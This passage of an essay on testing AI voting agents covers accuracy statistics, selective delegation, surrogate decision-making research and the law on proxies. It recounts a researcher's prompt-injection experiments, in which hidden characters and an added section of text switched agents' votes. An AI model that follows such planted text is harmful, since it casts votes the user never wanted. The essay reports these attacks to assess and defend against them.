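| A model given only her demographics | 41 |
| The side that won the real vote | 35 |

The agent comes close to Nora's own consistency, but its lead over the demographics-only model is less certain than it looks. Only the measures on which the two predict different votes help to show which is more accurate, because exactly one of them is right each time. If they disagreed on 15 measures, the agent must have been right on 11 and the model on 4. If the two were equally accurate, the agent would do at least this well by chance about 6% of the time. Nora would have some evidence that her agent uses what it knows about her, but a sceptic could reasonably ask for more.

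Rewording tests should include attempts to deceive the agent. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the Stanford class experiment, describes attacking his own agent. He explained his views on corporate governance to Claude Opus 4.5, then asked how to vote on a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. Hall then added a message in characters that the model can read but people can't see. In it, he claimed that major investors backed the proposal and told the agent to vote for it, and the agent switched to yes.

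Hall says that newer models often detect hidden text of this kind, and one success doesn't show how often the attack works. But he also changed a vote with text that anyone could read. He built a second agent, on Claude Sonnet 4, to imitate ISS, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote. The agent agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 shareholder proposals, but it opposed a proposal that Disney report on its diversity efforts until Hall added a section saying that major asset managers supported such ideas. An agent could score well on honest proposals and still be easy to manipulate once campaigners start writing proposals to influence it.

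### How many votes are enough

Suppose the agent matches Nora on its first ten test votes. If its long-run accuracy is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of ten matches in a row is *p*¹⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 74%. A perfect score on ten votes therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the agent's accuracy is at least about 74%.

To support a higher figure, a perfect record has to be long enough that *pⁿ* is no more than 0.05. That takes 29 votes for 90% accuracy and 59 for 95%. A test can also allow some errors if it is longer:

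| Errors allowed | Votes needed to support 90% accuracy | Votes needed to support 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The tester has to choose a row before the test. Otherwise, she could keep adding votes until the agent happened to pass.

Requiring a perfect record would also reject many good agents. An agent with a true accuracy of 95% has only a 23% chance of getting 29 votes right in a row, but a 41% chance of making no more than two errors in 61 votes. The longer test is therefore less likely to reject such an agent, and it is just as strict about the 90% claim.

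These numbers assume that each vote is separate evidence. Twenty-nine measures about zoning might all depend on one fact about Nora, such as how much she minds losing her parking space. An agent that knew this fact could get them all right and still be unable to predict her vote on a school tax. The test measures should therefore cover the subjects the agent will vote on.

Real ballots would take years to supply enough votes. According to Hall, California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions, so Nora would need three ballots of that length to reach 29. Practice measures are quicker, but reading 61 of them carefully is more work than most voters put into an election. The effort makes sense only if she expects the agent to vote for her many times.

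A fixed target may also be impossible to reach for some users. If Nora often changes her answer to the same question, even an agent that always predicts her more likely answer could score below 95%. This is another reason to publish her repeat votes beside the agent's score.

A company can make up for the shortage of votes from each user by pooling votes from many users. With ten test votes from each of 1,000 users, it has 10,000 predictions, and if 9,000 are right, it can be fairly sure that its system averages about 90%. But the average would be the same if every agent were 90% accurate or if 800 agents were 97.5% accurate and the other 200, which could include Nora's, were 60% accurate.

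Pooled results can still help Nora interpret her own test. Suppose the company knows that its agents fall into those two groups. If her agent gets all ten votes right, it is almost certainly one of the good ones. If it gets eight right, there is about a 57% chance that it is one of the bad ones, even though the good ones are four times as common. Both conclusions depend on her ten votes as well as the company's 10,000.

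### Voting only when confident

Under *selective delegation*, an agent votes when it is confident of its user's answer and asks the user otherwise. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) gives a formal rule for a related case, in which each agent in a group either votes or abstains. Each agent estimates the probability that its reliability is above a set level, and votes only if that probability exceeds a threshold. For example, an agent that is 65% sure it is more reliable than a coin toss would vote if the threshold were 50% and abstain if it were 75%.

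For Nora, the threshold determines how often the agent is wrong and how often it bothers her. Suppose her agent faces 100 measures. It is 95% confident about 40 of them, 80% confident about 30 and 60% confident about 30, and its confidence is well calibrated:

| When the agent votes | Votes cast | Wrong votes | Accuracy | Questions for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0 |
| If at least 80% confident | 70 | 8 | 89% | 30 |
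| If at least 95% confident | 40 | 2 | 95% | 60 |

The agent's *coverage* is the share of votes that it casts. Raising accuracy from 80% to 95% cuts coverage by more than half and leaves Nora with 60 measures to consider. A better model of Nora would let the agent vote on more measures at the same accuracy, because it would be confident about more of them.

Nora can set the threshold by deciding how bad a wrong vote would be. The agent should ask whenever

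(1 − confidence) × harm of a wrong vote > trouble of being asked

If a wrong vote is as bad as interrupting the user ten times, the agent should vote without asking only when it is more than 90% confident. For a measure that affects her own street, a user might consider a wrong vote as bad as 50 interruptions, which raises the threshold to 98%. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a similar approach for online organisations, in which a personal model would vote on routine matters and refer important or ambiguous ones to its user, according to *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder*.

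All of this depends on whether the agent's confidence is justified. The tester should check this separately at each confidence level, which takes still more votes. If the agent was right on 38 of the 40 test votes about which it was most confident, that would support claiming only about 85% accuracy at that level. The tester should also compare those 40 votes with the majority answer. The agent might be confident mainly about measures on which nearly everyone agrees, and then its accuracy would show little knowledge of Nora.

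Another problem arises when users don't reply. Suppose 48% of a city supports a measure, and agents vote correctly for 90% of supporters and 80% of opponents. They ask everyone else, and nobody answers. The yes share is then

(0.48 × 0.9) / (0.48 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.8) = 50.9%

The measure passes even though most residents oppose it and no agent has cast a wrong vote. A company therefore has to report both coverage and errors for each side and each group. If Nora doesn't answer, the agent should leave that part of her ballot blank, because voting on its best guess would defeat the purpose of the threshold.

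### How well people predict for one another

The test includes Nora's sister because people already make serious decisions for others, and their accuracy gives the agent a human standard to meet. When a patient can't decide about treatment, doctors often turn to a surrogate, usually a relative. Under US rules, surrogates are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, which amounts to the delegate standard.

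David Shalowitz and his co-authors combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the predictions were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

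That last finding is less settled than the others. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a similar median accuracy of 71%, with individual results from 33% to 100%. It also lists two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences or heard the patient talk about their values.

Even 68% can overstate how much surrogates know about the patient. A study of stroke treatment with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, found that patients and surrogates agreed 76.5% of the time across 200 pairs. They agreed 96% of the time on whether to give a clot-dissolving drug or nothing, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always predicting yes would have been more accurate than the surrogates.

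The researchers used a statistic called *kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Since 97.5% of surrogates also said yes, they would agree with patients about 95.1% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 96% of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On whether the patient would join one type of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

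A simple rule based on what most people want can match surrogates on a wider range of decisions. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) built one from surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones they left out.

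*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used demographics, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and the third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest more accurately than the person's partner did. The highest accuracy was 70.6%. Because demographics alone beat partners, the result is stronger evidence for statistical prediction than for detailed personal models.

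Language models trained on a patient's own writing are the closest medical equivalent of Nora's agent. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that language models have predicted average patient choices with about 70% accuracy, but that it was unclear whether they could capture differences between patients.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that personalised patient preference predictors (P4s) have a useful role. If the patient's records contain evidence of what she wanted, doctors and relatives can read it themselves, in context. If the records contain no such evidence, the model can only produce a plausible answer, at best based on what similar people want. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends P4s, pointing out that human surrogates are often inaccurate and find the task very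 stressful.

Marchegiani's dilemma applies to much of what Nora's agent would do. If she has told it how she would vote, a search of her chats is enough. But a personal model could be useful when many weak clues point the same way and nobody has time to read two years of chats about errands to find them. The test can detect this, because the agent would then outperform a model given only her demographics.

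Doctors rely on surrogates because the patient can't answer. An agent could ask Nora how she wants to vote, so predicting her choices as accurately as her sister does would not be enough to justify voting without asking her.

### Whether satisfied users were well represented

A company that only asks users whether they are happy with their agents may not learn how well those agents predict them. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, participants could barely tell which of two agents predicted them better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests a similar problem in a market with real goods.

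In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, and in the other two each agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

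People represented by Opus did better on most objective measures:

| Measure | Result with Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05, compared with 4.06 |

The median price was $12, so the differences were meaningful, but they had no visible effect on how fair people thought their deals were. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If people had no preference between the models, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. Forty-six percent of the participants said they would pay for such a service.

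Some of those 11 may have had good reasons. A person who got a book she really wanted through Haiku could be happier than if Opus had saved her $3 on a lamp. The participants were volunteers at the company that makes Claude, and were probably more favourable to the idea than most people. But the experiment shows that contented users can be at a measurable disadvantage without noticing.

Voters would have even less chance of noticing. The participants could see all four sets of results before they ranked them, and the prices gave researchers an independent measure. A voter sees only one result, which her own vote almost never decides. If Nora said she was satisfied with an agent that had voted on 20 ballot measures, she might mean only that it had saved her an evening. Comparing the agent's votes with votes she had recorded beforehand would be a much better test.

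### Whether accuracy is enough

Even if Nora's agent passed every part of the test, whether she should let it vote would depend partly on whether it matters more what the decision is or who makes it. Shalowitz and his co-authors raised this question about surrogates. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for others. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use them. The other five said they would not use one because they acted in the patient's best interests, as trustees do.

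Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for political proxies in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They say that people already leave most political decisions to others because they can't study every issue, and that representatives learn very little about what each voter wants. If agents handled the reading, ballots could have hundreds of questions, with more options than yes and no. People with less money or time, who tend to vote less, could have more influence if everyone had equal access to a proxy.

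Schneier and Sanders say an agent that votes for a user must not misread the user or the ballot, lean towards its maker's views or be open to hacking. It should ask the user when it is unsure. It could also guess her answer to a new question and then check with her, so that both learn how often it needs to ask. Schneier and Sanders consider agents that cast votes far more speculative than agents that advise.

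Hall is more sceptical after his experiments. He thinks current models are too vulnerable to attacks and mistakes to vote by themselves, and recommends using AI as one adviser among several. He also wants assistants to warn users when small changes in a proposal's wording change the recommendation. His approach is clearly better for a single measure such as Nora's, because the agent can still save her most of the reading and filling in the ballot takes her only a few more minutes. The case for letting an agent vote is stronger when there are hundreds of questions and she would otherwise skip nearly all of them.

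Better accuracy would answer some of Hall's objections, but four others would remain.

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so people who left voting to agents might form fewer considered views for the agents to represent. They also worry that people would start to believe an agent's account of their views. The loss would be smaller for measures that voters now skip or guess at. California's official guide to the 2024 ballot was 128 pages long, and few people are likely to have debated all of it. A long trial could measure the effect by comparing what people with and without agents know about the measures a year later.

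A human representative is accountable for a vote because they can explain it and lose an election over it. Nora could stop using an agent that misrepresented her, but she couldn't take back its vote. The error might come from the model, the company's instructions, a hidden message in the proposal or something she said herself. Someone would have to be responsible for finding the cause and telling other users who might be affected.

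Nora needs a record of how her agent voted so that she can check it. But anyone who could force her to show the record could punish her for the vote, and a vote buyer could demand it as proof. The secret ballot protects voters partly by leaving them without such proof. Deleting the record wouldn't fully solve this, because someone who obtained her user model could run it again to estimate how the agent voted.

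Secrecy also matters when voters choose delegates. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) compares systems that show people how others have delegated their votes with sealed systems that hide this. If delegations are visible, voters may copy one another and choose the same few delegates. The comparison relies on simulations because nobody yet operates a large sealed system.

Voting agents could concentrate control over votes. Hall notes that ISS and Glass Lewis have over 90% of the market for advice to large shareholders, and that a recommendation from ISS may move votes by 20 percentage points. He imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80% of such votes. Campaigners would then have only three models to influence, and could test different wordings on them until one worked. Nora's agent might pass her test and still be misled a month later by a measure written to exploit it.

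This last objection is the hardest to meet with evidence from individual users, because the danger comes from what their agents have in common. Regulators or independent researchers would have to test the main models together on the text of each new measure, and would need the power to stop agents from voting if something went wrong.

### Which votes people can delegate now

In public elections, delegating a vote generally means appointing another person. About one in ten Dutch voters use a proxy in national elections, according to *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, but the proxy must be another voter, which rules out an AI agent. American states generally don't allow proxies in public elections, although voters who need help can have someone mark the ballot as they direct. Under such rules, Nora would have to cast her own vote on the housing measure.

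Corporate voting allows much more delegation. Shareholders can usually appoint a proxy, and fund managers vote on behalf of millions of investors. Hall says that JPMorgan is reportedly replacing human advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ to help vote $7 trillion of clients' assets. The manager keeps the legal power to vote but can use software to decide how. Such a system would apply the manager's principles, though, and would act as each investor's voting agent only if it also learned what that investor wanted.

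Online organisations go furthest in letting agents vote, because their members vote with digital tokens and software can control an account directly. *Cybergov V0* describes a system of language models that votes automatically in referendums on Polkadot and Kusama, two blockchain networks. Its developers argue that current AI should not govern alone. The system acts as a delegate for the community and does not copy one member's views, so its use is not evidence that personal agents work.

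These organisations have a practical reason to try agents. The Hoover Institution's *Liquid Democracy* (2025) reports that where members can delegate their votes, few take part and a small number of delegates accumulate much of the power. The organisations could also be a good place to run the test, since many vote often and keep public records. A member could cast her own votes for six months while her agent recorded its predictions, then hand over routine votes only if the agent passed.

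Election law has less effect on agents that only advise. Hall and his colleagues estimate that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT for political advice. If Nora copied her assistant's recommendation onto her ballot without reading the measure, her vote would be legal, and any error the assistant had made about her would affect that vote as much as if the assistant had cast it.
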